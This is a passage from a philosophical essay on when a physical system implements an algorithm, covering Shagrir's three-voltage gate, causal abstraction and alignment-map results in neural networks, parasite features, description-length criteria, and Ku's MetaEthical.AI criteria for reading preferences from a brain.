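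The remaining 3,628,800 tables are still far too many for anyone who wants a single answer. They all have the same pattern of arrows and differ only in which state has which name. For most purposes this is harmless, because it doesn't matter whether a counter's third state is called 3 or C. But it matters when the names are "wants to stay dry" and "wants to get wet", because we hoped to use the physical model to choose between them.

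### Mechanisms and functions

Critics also object that Chalmers's automata leave out too much. Chalmers holds that we can translate any other computing architecture into a combinatorial-state automaton, but Sprevak replies that the translation loses features that matter. A Turing machine separates its control, in the head that reads and writes, from its data, on the tape. In the translation, both become entries in one long list. Miłkowski similarly objects that the account is too narrow for the behavioural sciences and omits properties psychologists need, such as timing.

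Losing the distinction between control and data is a problem for anyone looking for preferences. A bare list of components doesn't mark which are wants and which are machinery, so it doesn't include Armstrong and Mindermann's division between reward function and planner. We would have to add that division ourselves, and we couldn't use the causal conditions to check whether we had drawn it in the right place.

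One remedy is to describe the machine in more detail. *Implementation as Resemblance* (2020) treats a computing architecture as a sort of blueprint, which may specify a tape, a head, or even what the symbols represent. A system implements the architecture to the extent that it shares those features. A pail of water, for example, has no read/write head, so it implements very little.

The main rival to Chalmers's approach is Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, on which only the states of functional mechanisms can be computational states. On one reading, Piccinini drops the relation of implementation and asks directly whether a system is a computing mechanism. This rules out the rock with the watch, since nothing in it has the function of comparing walkers' utilities. It also gives us a reason to ignore the camera in the woman's pocket, which isn't part of the mechanism that moves her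 hand.

We can learn a calculator's function by asking its designers, but with a brain we need to explain where functions come from without mentioning what its owner wants, or we would be assuming the values we were trying to find. Piccinini also thinks we need to know the task the mechanism performs in its surroundings, including which outside events cause which internal ones. The surroundings may extend only as far as a computer's keyboard and display, or an animal's sensory receptors and muscle fibres.

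### A gate with three voltage bands

Even with separate parts and reliable connections, a system can run two algorithms at once. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes an electronic gate with two inputs. A voltage counts as low if it is under 2.5 volts, medium between 2.5 and 5, and high between 5 and 10. The gate's output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

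| Inputs | Output | Medium counts as 0 | Medium counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes "and" if we group medium voltages with low ones, and "or" if we group them with high ones. This doesn't rely on Putnam's trick, because the gate is reliable, it would respond correctly to inputs it never receives, and each grouping is an ordinary range of voltages.

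Shagrir argues that a larger circuit can also have two readings, even though we have to use one threshold throughout. Four of these gates in a row can be four "ands" or four "ors", but not "and", "or", "and", "or". He therefore adds a second type of gate, which computes "and" at either threshold. If we alternate the two types, starting with the new one, the row computes four "ands" with the threshold at 5 volts and "and", "or", "and", "or" at 2.5 volts. He concludes that one could build a system that implements two different automata of the same size, however large. He has no formal proof and doesn't think that most systems are like this, but he argues that such systems are physically possible and that engineers could probably build them.

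Matthias Scheutz proposed a condition that might exclude one of the two readings. He worried about arbitrary groupings of states, with some reason, because Christopher Moore had shown in 1990 that one can embed a universal Turing machine in the motion of a single particle bouncing between mirrors. Scheutz takes the grouping from an established physical theory, such as circuit theory, and defines the automaton that captures all the system's causal structure under that grouping. The system then implements this automaton and any other that is no more complex. Shagrir replies that the full automaton for his gate is a rule with three values, and that both "and" and "or" follow from it.

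We could insist that only the full automaton counts. Shagrir finds this arbitrary, because a person would then no longer count as having a mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two. The rule is more appealing for finding values, since the full automaton leaves nothing out. But we still couldn't tell from it whether a medium signal in the woman's brain is a weak desire for the umbrella or no desire for it.

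Piccinini's appeal to a system's surroundings helps in some cases. If any output above 2.5 volts moves an arm and anything lower does not, we have a reason to count a medium output as 1. Shagrir answers that we could wire a different gate so that a medium output produces a small movement, and we would then have to decide whether a small movement counts as moving. Similarly, if the woman half lifts the umbrella from its stand, we can group this with taking it or with leaving it, and each grouping fits a different reading of the gate. Specifying outputs by their physics would settle the matter, but it would imply that a robot with metal arms could never run the same algorithm as a person.

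Chalmers isn't troubled by systems that run several automata. A computer can run two programs at once, and if both were minds, he would expect two minds. He suggests that we attribute a mind to a system together with an automaton. Shagrir thinks the consequences are more serious. In a companion paper, *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012), he argues that the result creates problems about knowledge and undermines the idea that the mental supervenes on the physical, so that there is no mental difference without a physical one.

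### The multiple-computations theorem

Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, approach the problem using statistical mechanics. A system's *microstate* is its total state, and a *macrostate* is a set of microstates that share a feature, such as volume. We can sort the same microstates into macrostates in infinitely many ways, and at every moment the system is in one macrostate from each sorting. On their account, a computation consists of a physical process together with a choice of which macrostates to call 1 and which to call 0. They argue that physics provides the process but gives no reason to prefer one sorting over the rest.

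Hemmo and Shenker's *multiple-computations theorem*, a weaker form of Putnam's result, holds that some systems complex enough to compute at all implement more than one computation in a single process. They regard this as uncontroversial, but their general derivation assumes the simple mapping account. Someone who accepts Chalmers's conditions therefore has to rely on particular examples, such as Shagrir's gate.

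If every computation of the right kind were a mind, a brain that ran several would have several minds. Hemmo and Shenker call this the *many-minds problem*. Each of these computations occupies the whole brain, unlike the different jobs done by different parts of the brain. Each of us seems to have only one mind, so we need some fact that singles out one computation.

Hemmo and Shenker argue that the environment doesn't settle which computation a system runs. On the view they reject, a laptop is running a word processor because its screen and its user respond to some of its physical features and ignore the others. They object that the environment, like the laptop, has many macrostates. Electromagnetic forces link some features of the user to some features of the laptop, while gravity links others. To say which link matters, we have to prefer some features of the user over others, and if we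 appeal to a further observer for this, the same question arises about that observer.

Hemmo and Shenker consider a version close to Piccinini's, in which the relevant environment is the junctions between nerves and muscles, where signals from the brain produce behaviour. These junctions also have many macrostates. If we choose the ones that correspond to what we ordinarily recognise as behaviour, then we are using behaviour to select the computation, and they agree with Putnam that this collapses into behaviourism.

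The regress is less of a problem if we keep Chalmers's conditions. Most ways of sorting the states of a nerve and a muscle would not support a reliable machine table, so we could discard them. Hemmo and Shenker would answer that these sortings are as real as the ones that do support a table, but anyone who asks for a machine table has already given a reason to prefer the latter. That reason doesn't help with the three-band gate, where both sortings support a reliable table.

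Their own solution is the identity theory, the view that each type of mental state is a type of physical state. Some of a brain's many macrostates are identical with the person's experiences. The chain of observers stops there, because a brain state can be a pain or a wish without anyone observing it from outside. This also explains why we see a laptop as running a word processor, since some of the brain states that are our experiences respond to certain features of the laptop and not to others.

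If this is right, there is a fact about what the woman wants that doesn't depend on how anyone chooses to read her brain, which is what an AI serving her would need. But we can't learn from the theory which brain state is identical with which wish, and we couldn't just look up the answer in a complete causal model of her brain. The theory also makes the algorithm less important than Ku's approach requires. Hemmo and Shenker hold that a state's physical type makes it mental, and that describing it as part of a computation is at most convenient. They also hold that one type of mental state can't occur in different physical types, so a system running the woman's decision algorithm in some other material might not share her values.

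### Both readings of the forager

The forager's circuit runs its rule in a much stronger sense than the rock runs 0101. Cells b and d are separate parts, an experimenter can set either one without changing the other, and the animal's next move follows reliably from their settings. The circuit therefore implements a combinatorial-state automaton. The automaton's table under the natural and reversed readings is as follows.

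| Component | Natural reading | Reversed reading |
|---|---|---|
| New belief | the food is where the sensor indicates | the food is on the opposite side |
| New attitude to food | same as before | same as before |
| Movement | right if b and d, as labelled, match; otherwise left | right if b and d, as labelled, match; otherwise left |

The reversed table has an odd first row, but for implementation Chalmers requires only that the physical parts follow the table, whatever the states represent. Whether the surroundings fix what b refers to is a separate question.

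Suppose d has been 1 throughout the animal's life, so the rows with d = 0 have never been used. If the experimenter now sets d to 0, the animal does what those rows specify, and both readings still predict the same movement. If she tries all eight combinations of s, b and d, both tables will give the correct next state and movement every time.

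## Attributing algorithms to artificial neural networks

Nobody has a complete causal model of a brain, so we can't use one to test proposed conditions for when a system implements an algorithm. Artificial neural networks are the nearest substitute. They are programs made of many simple units, each of which computes a number from the outputs of earlier units. Training adjusts the weights in these computations until the network does its task well. Researchers can record every unit, set any unit to any value, and run the network again on the same input. Geiger and colleagues say that we often have the unlimited access to these networks that they imagined having to brains, restricted only by the amount of computation required. If several algorithms fit a network equally well, missing data is not the reason.

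### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues describe both the network and the algorithm as *causal models*, which are sets of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the values of others. An *intervention* replaces one or more of these mechanisms. The simplest kind replaces a mechanism with a constant, so the variable keeps that value whatever values the others take.

Their example of an algorithm is a circuit of three XNOR gates. It has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 match, B2 is 1 if A3 and A4 match, and the output, C, is 1 if B1 and B2 match. Psychologists have long used a task with this structure. They show two pairs of objects and ask whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, also holds within the second. The answer is yes if the first pair is two circles and the second is two squares, or if the first is a circle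 and a square and the second is a star and a moon. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons have not shown that they can. If we hold B2 at 1, C depends only on A1 and A2.

*Causal abstraction* is a relation between a detailed model L, such as a network, and a simpler model H, such as this circuit. It needs two translations. One, τ, turns states of L into states of H, and the other, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. The condition is that, for every intervention i that ω covers,

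τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Intervening on the network, letting it run, and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the circuit with it. The simple mapping account required this agreement only when nobody intervenes on the system. Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata already required more, and Geiger and colleagues use causal models to make his idea precise.

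### Which hidden units stand for which variable

Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand that satisfies the condition. It has four input units, x1 to x4, two layers of four hidden units, and one output unit. The first hidden layer computes

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- h3 = max(0, x3 − x4) and h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

If the first two inputs match, h1 and h2 are both 0, and if they differ, exactly one of them is 1. In the second hidden layer, two units sum to the absolute difference between h1 + h2 and h3 + h4, and the other two hold h1 + h2 and h3 + h4. The output unit adds the first two, subtracts 0.99 times the sum of the other two, and replaces a negative result with 0. An output of 0 means yes, and anything above 0 means no.

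| Inputs | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | Network's output | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The units h1 and h2 together stand for B1, which is 1 when they are equal, and h3 and h4 stand for B2 in the same way. The map leaves out the second hidden layer because nothing in the circuit corresponds to it.

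To test the map, we can give the network the inputs 1, 0, 0, 0, so that the first pair differs and the answer is no. If we then set h1 and h2 to 0, the output becomes 0, which means yes. The matching intervention on the circuit sets B1 to 1, and C also becomes 1. But if we set h1 and h2 to 0.5, they are equal, so B1 should be 1 and the answer should again be yes, but the network outputs 0.01. The map therefore has to leave out such values, which no input produces. Geiger and colleagues allow this, because their maps need not cover every state.

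### Interchange interventions

We can intervene using only values the network really produces by taking them from another run. In an *interchange intervention*, we run the network on one input, the source, and record the values of the units that supposedly stand for a variable in the algorithm. We then run the network on a second input, the base, but replace those units' values with the recorded ones. We make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two answers. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. An accuracy of 100% on a large test set is strong evidence that the causal condition holds for swaps of that kind.

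Trained networks are less tidy than the one above, because training tends to spread a variable over many units and to use each unit for several variables. Geiger and other co-authors had earlier trained a network on the same-or-different task and looked for groups of units that represented B1 and B2, but found none. They did find the circuit after rotating the space of a layer's activity, which means describing the layer by weighted sums of its units instead of one unit at a time. For example, the sum of two units' activity might represent a variable while their difference represents something else.

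A reversible redescription of this sort is called an *alignment map*. A computer can search for one automatically by adjusting the map until the swaps produce the algorithm's answers. In Geiger and colleagues' definition of implementation, we therefore first redescribe the network with an alignment map and then group the new variables. The definition does not specify which alignment maps we may use.

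### The theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, worked out what happens if we allow all of them. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could list them one after another. This is true of text and of digital images.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input, so two different inputs never lead to the same hidden state.
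- From every layer, each possible answer is reachable, because some hidden state there would make the network give it.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

Given these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network under some alignment map, as long as we intervene only with values that arise from inputs and earlier swaps.

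The proof begins by giving each hidden state that can occur its own value on every coordinate of the redescribed layer. There are enough values because the states are countable and the real numbers are not. Any single coordinate then identifies the input, so we can read the value of any variable from it. Swapping coordinates between inputs creates combinations that no input would produce. For each of these, we work out what the algorithm would answer and let the map send the combination to a hidden state from which the network gives that answer. The third assumption ensures that such states exist, and there are always enough of them because the network is continuous.

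This resembles the labelling of Chalmers's recorder, except that an alignment map can define each component by the activity of a whole layer. Geiger and colleagues think the result plausibly applies to earlier causal accounts of implementation as well. This seems doubtful for Chalmers's definition, which requires separate regions for the components. But keeping that requirement has a serious drawback, because the trained network whose B1 and B2 overlap would then not implement the circuit either.

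The theorem establishes for networks roughly what Putnam claimed about systems with the right inputs and outputs. If it applied to the woman's brain, experiments couldn't rule out the rival algorithms, because for each algorithm, some map would make the result of every experiment match that algorithm's predictions.

### Networks that can't do the task

An existence proof doesn't show that anyone can find these maps, so Sutter and colleagues searched for them. They used three increasingly flexible kinds of map. The first only picks out individual units, and the second is a rotation. The third is a separate reversible neural network, which they could make larger or smaller.

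The first experiment used a same-or-different task in which each object was a list of four numbers. A trained three-layer network answered correctly more than 99% of the time. The experiment tested three algorithms as possible accounts of how the network did this. The first compares the objects within each of two pairs and then compares the results, the second works out only the first comparison as a separate step, and the third begins by copying the first object.

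Picking out individual units generally gave the worst scores. With rotations, the scores of the first two algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the comparisons are easiest to find early in the network. With the most flexible map, their scores were nearly perfect in every layer. So where the network appeared to keep a variable depended on the choice of map. The copying algorithm scored about 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem suggests that a suitable map should exist. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small to find it, since the hidden units do seem to retain the first object.

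They then tried untrained networks with random weights. With the most flexible map, they still reached more than 80% on the algorithm that compares both pairs.

Sutter and colleagues found more striking results in language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The task was to complete a sentence that introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the names appear, which it uses to choose the other person's name. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but the flexible map fitted the algorithm to models of every size. It scored 100% even on models with random weights. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that can do the task. The most likely explanation is that the map, rather than the network, implements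 the algorithm. The hidden state retains information about the names even when the weights are random, and a flexible map can learn to find it and give the rest of the network a state that leads to the right name.

Limiting the map changes the results. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only as training went on. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose as the model improved.

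This pattern inclines Sutter and colleagues to trust linear maps, but they admit that they can't justify this formally. Even rotations, which are linear, may have learned part of the task, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Some networks seem to store information in non-linear ways that linear maps would miss, but if we allow non-linear maps, we have no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Ku's specification includes a rule for weighing complexity against accuracy.

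A network can also have several explanations at once. A 2025 study by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, which Sutter and colleagues cite, showed that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match different parts of it.

### Parasite features

Using only linear maps doesn't rule out every spurious attribution. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that chooses singular or plural verbs correctly. Suppose we add a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but doesn't affect the rest of the model. The model behaves exactly as before, but a linear map can now make the subject's gender seem to determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

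For example, suppose the extra unit is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Another direction in the layer controls the verb. It is −0.5 for a singular subject, and the verb becomes plural when it is above 0. Our map treats the sum of these two numbers as one variable and their difference as another. The sum is −1.5 for "the man" and 0.5 for "the woman". If we take the run for "the man" and change its sum to 0.5 while keeping its difference, the extra unit becomes 0 and the verb direction becomes 0.5. The verb becomes plural, as it would in a model with this odd rule, even though the model doesn't use the extra unit in its computation.

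A *parasite feature* is a variable of this kind that a map creates by joining a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. The 2026 paper proves that an invertible linear map can create one whenever both directions exist and the inputs are separated well enough. A similar theorem with stricter assumptions covers rotations.

The researchers also found parasite features in existing models, without adding any units. Their map rotates the layer and then applies a further linear transformation to two of its coordinates, which makes it only slightly more flexible than a rotation. With this map they could make a Pythia model appear to choose plural verbs for women and singular verbs for men.

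Their second case is more worrying because the algorithm is reasonable. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy, and an obvious hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying the one. For example, 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so if we replace the carry variable's value in the first sum with its value from the second, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't produce this result reliably, but the slightly more flexible map could.

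Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the map had used. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. So the model hardly needed the supposed carry variable to add. This is good evidence that the model doesn't normally use that variable, but not proof, because a network can sometimes make up for a missing part. The model might also carry the one in some non-linear way that the map didn't capture.

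The same mistake could occur with values. Suppose some activity in the woman's brain registers that the sky is grey, and separate activity moves her hand towards the umbrella stand. We could map the two together onto a desire to stay dry. Every swap might give the right movement, even if she takes the umbrella because her sister gave it to her. A useful second test would be to remove the supposed desire and see whether her choices change, though spare capacity in the brain could make either result misleading.

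### Generalization as a test of maps

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. They say that even a contrived alignment map shows us how to control the network in the way the algorithm describes, which is enough for implementation in a minimal sense. But not every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. We see only a small sample of what a system does, and we usually want to know how it will behave in new situations and after further learning. They therefore propose choosing the maps we use to explain a system by how well they generalize and predict.

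In their example, a child succeeds at the same-or-different task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she does it by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. The same internal state that represented "same expression" should then represent "same direction". A map that picks out that state will predict her answers with arrows, but a map we built case by case from her answers about faces probably won't.

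They also describe a second circuit that gives the same answers as the XNOR circuit but computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It has no variable for whether the second pair match. We can still recover that information by combining the final answer with a comparison of the first pair, so the XNOR circuit is a causal abstraction of this one too. But to change the first comparison while leaving the second alone, we have to rewrite the rule that produces the final answer. Geiger and colleagues think that our reluctance to say that this circuit runs the XNOR algorithm is a judgement about what makes a good explanation.

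The experiments give their proposal some support. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the map scored low. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as prices in a different currency. However, the result depends on how different the new cases are. In the main experiments, the flexible maps worked on new sentences of the same kind, even for models that couldn't do the task. We would have to say how far a map must generalize before we accept it.

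This test makes sense for an AI serving the woman, because a map that fits only her past choices would be useless in new situations. The test would reject the contrived maps in the theorem and probably many parasite features, since a link between two unrelated directions is likely to fail somewhere.

But the test doesn't rule out the reversed reading of the forager, which will predict the animal's movements on new ground, with new food and after new experiences exactly as well as the natural reading. Generalization can show that b and d are real parts of how the animal works, but not which value of d is the liking.

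### What carries over to brains

The definitions apply to any system we can describe as a causal model, and neuroscientists already face the same choice of maps. They commonly fit a linear map from recorded activity to the variables of a computational model, reasoning that if a linear map can extract some information, other parts of the brain can probably use it too. Some critics think even linear maps are too permissive, while others think they are needlessly restrictive. The experiments on random networks suggest that a good fit under a flexible map may be due more to the map than to the brain.

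The theorem itself is harder to transfer to brains. It concerns networks whose layers run in sequence and keep all the information about the input, whereas brains have loops and seem to discard much of what reaches the senses. We could unroll the loops in time, treating the brain at each moment as a new layer, but the loss of information would remain. A brain's possible inputs may also be uncountable, and its cells are noisy. The proof therefore doesn't cover brains, but unrestricted maps may still be unsafe to use on them, because a brain keeps so much information about its surroundings that a similar construction might work.

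A network also comes with its variables and mechanisms specified, because engineers wrote them down. For a brain, someone has to choose a causal model first, and Geiger and colleagues say any precise claim about what a brain implements starts from such a model. Ku assumes we have one. With it, we could perform every swap on the woman's brain that we can perform on a language model. We could even start the same brain twice from the same state, which no laboratory can do. But we would still have to choose a class of maps. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on these maps to differ between biological and artificial systems, so the success of linear maps on language models gives only weak grounds for using them on her brain.

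## Choosing the simplest mapping in the MetaEthical.AI specification

The experiments on artificial neural networks left open how to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. One option is to measure complexity and error in bits and choose the attribution with the lowest total. Ku uses a criterion of this kind in MetaEthical.AI. She requires a brain's decision algorithm to compress the brain's causal workings, and she adds rationality conditions to help choose among the algorithms that do.

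### Kolmogorov complexity and two-part codes

Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints an object. A sequence of a million zeros has low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because any program that prints it has to contain nearly the whole record. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that the more regular a sequence is, the lower its complexity.

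Statisticians use the same idea to choose between hypotheses. In a *two-part code*, they state a hypothesis, then state the data using it, and prefer the hypothesis that gives the shortest total. A very simple hypothesis leaves a lot of data to spell out, while a very detailed one takes many bits to state. *Meaningful Information* describes an object's Kolmogorov complexity in this way, as the smallest combined length of a machine and a program from which that machine reconstructs the object.

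If we halve a hypothesis's prior probability for every bit it takes to state, the hypothesis with the lowest total is also the most probable given the data. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* derives this result by taking logarithms in Bayes's rule. The method replaces an unknown prior probability with a fixed one that depends on how we encode hypotheses.

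When the data come from a brain and the hypothesis is about beliefs and desires, we also need a mapping between the two to turn a claim about what a person wants into a prediction about their brain. So we have to add up the bits needed to describe the mapping, the algorithm, and whatever the algorithm fails to predict.

For example, suppose we use the model of the woman's brain to work out whether she would take her umbrella in each of 1,024 situations, and find that she would in about three out of ten. We have three candidate descriptions of all these choices. The numbers are invented and far too small for a real brain.

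The first candidate is a belief-desire model. Its 60-bit mapping specifies which brain activity counts as her credence in rain and which as her utilities, and its 80-bit algorithm compares expected utilities. The model wrongly predicts her choice in four situations, where she leaves without the umbrella although her credences and utilities favour taking it. Identifying one of 1,024 situations takes 10 bits, which is enough to correct the prediction because there are only two options. The four corrections therefore take 40 bits.

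The second candidate follows Putnam's method. Its 10-bit algorithm is "take the umbrella in state A and leave it in state B". The mapping is a list that labels each of the 1,024 brain states A or B, and we write it after seeing her choices. Since one label is more common, we can compress the list to about 900 bits. The third candidate models the brain neuron by neuron. It needs no mapping, because its variables are the cells themselves, but it takes 600 bits to state their connections.

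| Model | Mapping | Algorithm | Corrections | Total | Total without the mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-desire | 60 | 80 | 40 | 180 | 120 |
| Putnam-style | 900 | 10 | 0 | 910 | 10 |
| Neuron-by-neuron | 0 | 600 | 0 | 600 | 600 |

The belief-desire model has the lowest total by a wide margin. If we didn't count the mapping, the Putnam-style model would beat the other two with only 10 bits, even though all its information about the woman is in the mapping.

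Counting the bits in the mapping is still not enough, because the 900-bit mapping is a plain list and we can specify the same labels more briefly. We can define A as the set of brain states from which the belief-desire model, with its four corrections, leads to taking the umbrella. This mapping takes 180 bits, so the Putnam-style total falls to 190. Under this mapping, the brain runs a rule without any beliefs or desires, and the reasoning about rain takes place in the mapping itself. Something similar probably happened when flexible maps made untrained language models appear to run an algorithm. We therefore need a separate limit on the mapping as well as a low total.

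Two-part codes have a related problem even without a mapping. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) points out that a hypothesis which allows only the observed data always achieves the lowest total. The paper recommends a description that is almost as short overall but has a simple first part. In the umbrella example, if we made the four corrections part of the woman's algorithm, the algorithm would take 120 bits and fit every choice, and the total would still be 180. The recommended rule favours the shorter algorithm and leaves the four cases as exceptions to how she decides.

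### Ku's criteria for a decision algorithm

Ku's specification in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* starts with a causal Markov model of the brain. She takes the notion of a causal model from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and in a Markov model each state depends only on the one just before it. A brain's decision algorithm is then the one that best satisfies these criteria:

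- It has the mathematical form of a decision algorithm, which is a tuple, or ordered list of components. For the walker, the list might contain her credences, her utilities, the actions open to her, and the rule by which she chooses.
- There is an implementation function that maps brain states to decision states, and two ways of getting from a brain state to a decision event always agree.
- It compresses the brain's causal transition function, the rule that determines which state comes next, at a high rate.
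- It is probabilistically coherent. If the walker's credence in rain is 0.3, her credence in no rain is 0.7. Her credences also have to fit the causal models she has in mind, so if she thinks dark clouds bring rain, seeing them should make her expect it more.
- It is instrumentally rational, which means that it chooses what best serves its utilities given its credences. This covers both ordinary utilities and higher-order ones about what to value or how to decide.
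- It is ambitious, so it accounts for as much as it can through the decision algorithm.

On its most natural interpretation, the second criterion requires two procedures to agree. One translates the present brain state into a decision state and lets the algorithm produce the decision. The other lets the brain run and translates the result. Putnam's account of implementation has a similar requirement, but Ku wants more than a match on one run. She explained in a comment that she looks at a brain's responses to all possible inputs, so the woman's choices under skies she will never see also count, as Chalmers would want.

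Ku also uses an older, shorter formula, which she repeated in a 2021 post, *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*. It selects an algorithm that is isomorphic to the brain's causal processes and best compresses the brain's behaviour while maximizing charity. *Charity* is the principle, from the philosophy of language, that we should prefer interpretations that make someone's beliefs coherent and their choices rational. In the longer list, the implementation function replaces isomorphism, and coherence and instrumental rationality specify what charity requires. The shorter formula uses "isomorphic" loosely, since a strict isomorphism is one-to-one and many brain states have to map to the same decision state.

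The formula also reflects Ku's two main philosophical sources. She told a commenter on the 2021 post that she combines Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation with Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett's idea helps specify which roles physical states must play to count as beliefs or desires.

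Ambition is new in the list. Without it, we could pick out one small circuit, such as the one that makes the woman blink when something comes near her eye, and describe it as an agent that wants to protect the eye. This algorithm would be short, coherent and perfectly rational, but it would ignore almost everything she cares about. Ambition therefore serves some of the same purpose as counting corrections in a two-part code.

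The post reproduces only the upper levels of a longer outline, and at those levels Ku doesn't specify whether the compression rate includes the bits for the implementation function. Her wording suggests that it does, because we can't recover the brain's transitions from a decision algorithm without the function that connects the two. Leaving those bits out would be a serious mistake, because we could then label each brain state "wants to carry the umbrella" or "wants to leave it" after seeing what the woman does, and attach a tiny algorithm that always acts on the label. This algorithm has the right form and is coherent, rational and ambitious, so the only thing that counts against it is the number of bits needed to list the labels.

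The two versions also differ in what the algorithm has to compress, which is behaviour in the older formula and the brain's whole causal transition function in the list. A belief-desire model can predict the umbrella choices with few bits, but it leaves out most of what individual cells do. If describing the cells takes 550 more bits, the belief-desire total rises to 730, and the neuron-by-neuron model is shorter at 600. Ku can still exclude the neuron-by-neuron model because it doesn't have the form of a decision algorithm, but then that criterion, rather than compression, gets us from cells to preferences.

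Counting the mapping also adds bits to high-level descriptions. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* discusses this problem in an argument about consciousness and Solomonoff induction (SI), a method of prediction that gives simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability. A computer's application programs run on programming languages, which run on machine code, which runs on logic gates, which consist of electrical components. Each layer adds bits to the mapping from the physics to the application. A brain's preferences may similarly lie several layers above its cells, so a realistic mapping would take far more than 60 bits.

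That post conjectures that there is a simple general theory of implementation, from which we could derive the layers instead of listing them. But it also describes implementation as an unsolved technical problem and says the correct theory might not be computable, which would make it infinitely complex by the standards of Solomonoff induction. Ku's implementation function doesn't remove this difficulty, because it specifies what a successful mapping has to achieve without giving a short way to find one.

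### Ku's criteria and the forager

Ku's criteria treat the two readings of the forager almost identically. Both take b as a belief about where the food is and d as an attitude to food, but the reversed reading swaps the labels on the values of each, so the animal wants to avoid food and is always wrong about where it is.

Both readings have the form of a decision algorithm, with a belief, an attitude to food and a choice of movement. Both also satisfy the implementation requirement, because the movement each predicts from b and d is always the one the physical animal makes.

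The readings are also equally coherent. On each, the forager is certain that the food is on one side and not on the other, so its credences add up to 1. It has no causal model of its surroundings that could conflict with its beliefs. If we added one, we could reverse the labels in it too.

The readings are equally rational, since the animal's movements make sense on both, and equally ambitious, because both account for every movement.

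This leaves compression, where the reversed mapping seems a few bits longer because it needs an extra negation for each label. But this assumes that our programming language uses 1 for "the food is on the right" and for "wants food". We could equally use 1 for "the food is on the left" and for "wants to avoid food". In that language, the reversed mapping copies b and d directly and the natural one needs the negations. Neither language is odd, so the few bits of difference come from a choice of language we made before we looked at the animal.

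*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* mentions the same arbitrariness in the case of experience. We have to decide whether a signal in someone else's brain is a 1 or a 0, and the abstract computation doesn't settle this, so we can't tell whether their reports mean what ours would.

Ku's criteria do exclude some other readings of the forager. One reading, that it acts from habit and has no attitude to food, doesn't have the form of a decision algorithm. Another, which attributes a separate wish to every combination of b and d, takes more bits than a single attitude combined with a belief, though the difference is slight in so small an animal.

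A stronger form of charity would also exclude the reversed reading. In a discussion about whether consciousness exists, Ku wrote that if we can interpret someone either as nearly always saying false things or as often saying true ones, we need a compelling reason to choose the former. Applied to the forager's beliefs, this principle favours the natural reading, because on the reversed reading the animal is never right. Once we know what b means, we can work out what d means from the animal's movements.

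However, Ku's list requires only that beliefs be coherent, not that they be true. Adding truth to the list would also give strange results in some cases. Suppose a surgeon crosses the wires from the forager's sensor, so that b is now 1 when the food is on the left. The animal's d is still 1, but it now walks away from its food every time. Most of us would say that it still wants to eat and that the surgeon has deceived it. But if we choose the interpretation that makes its present beliefs true, then b = 1 now means that the food is on the left, and the animal walks away because the operation has made it want to avoid food.

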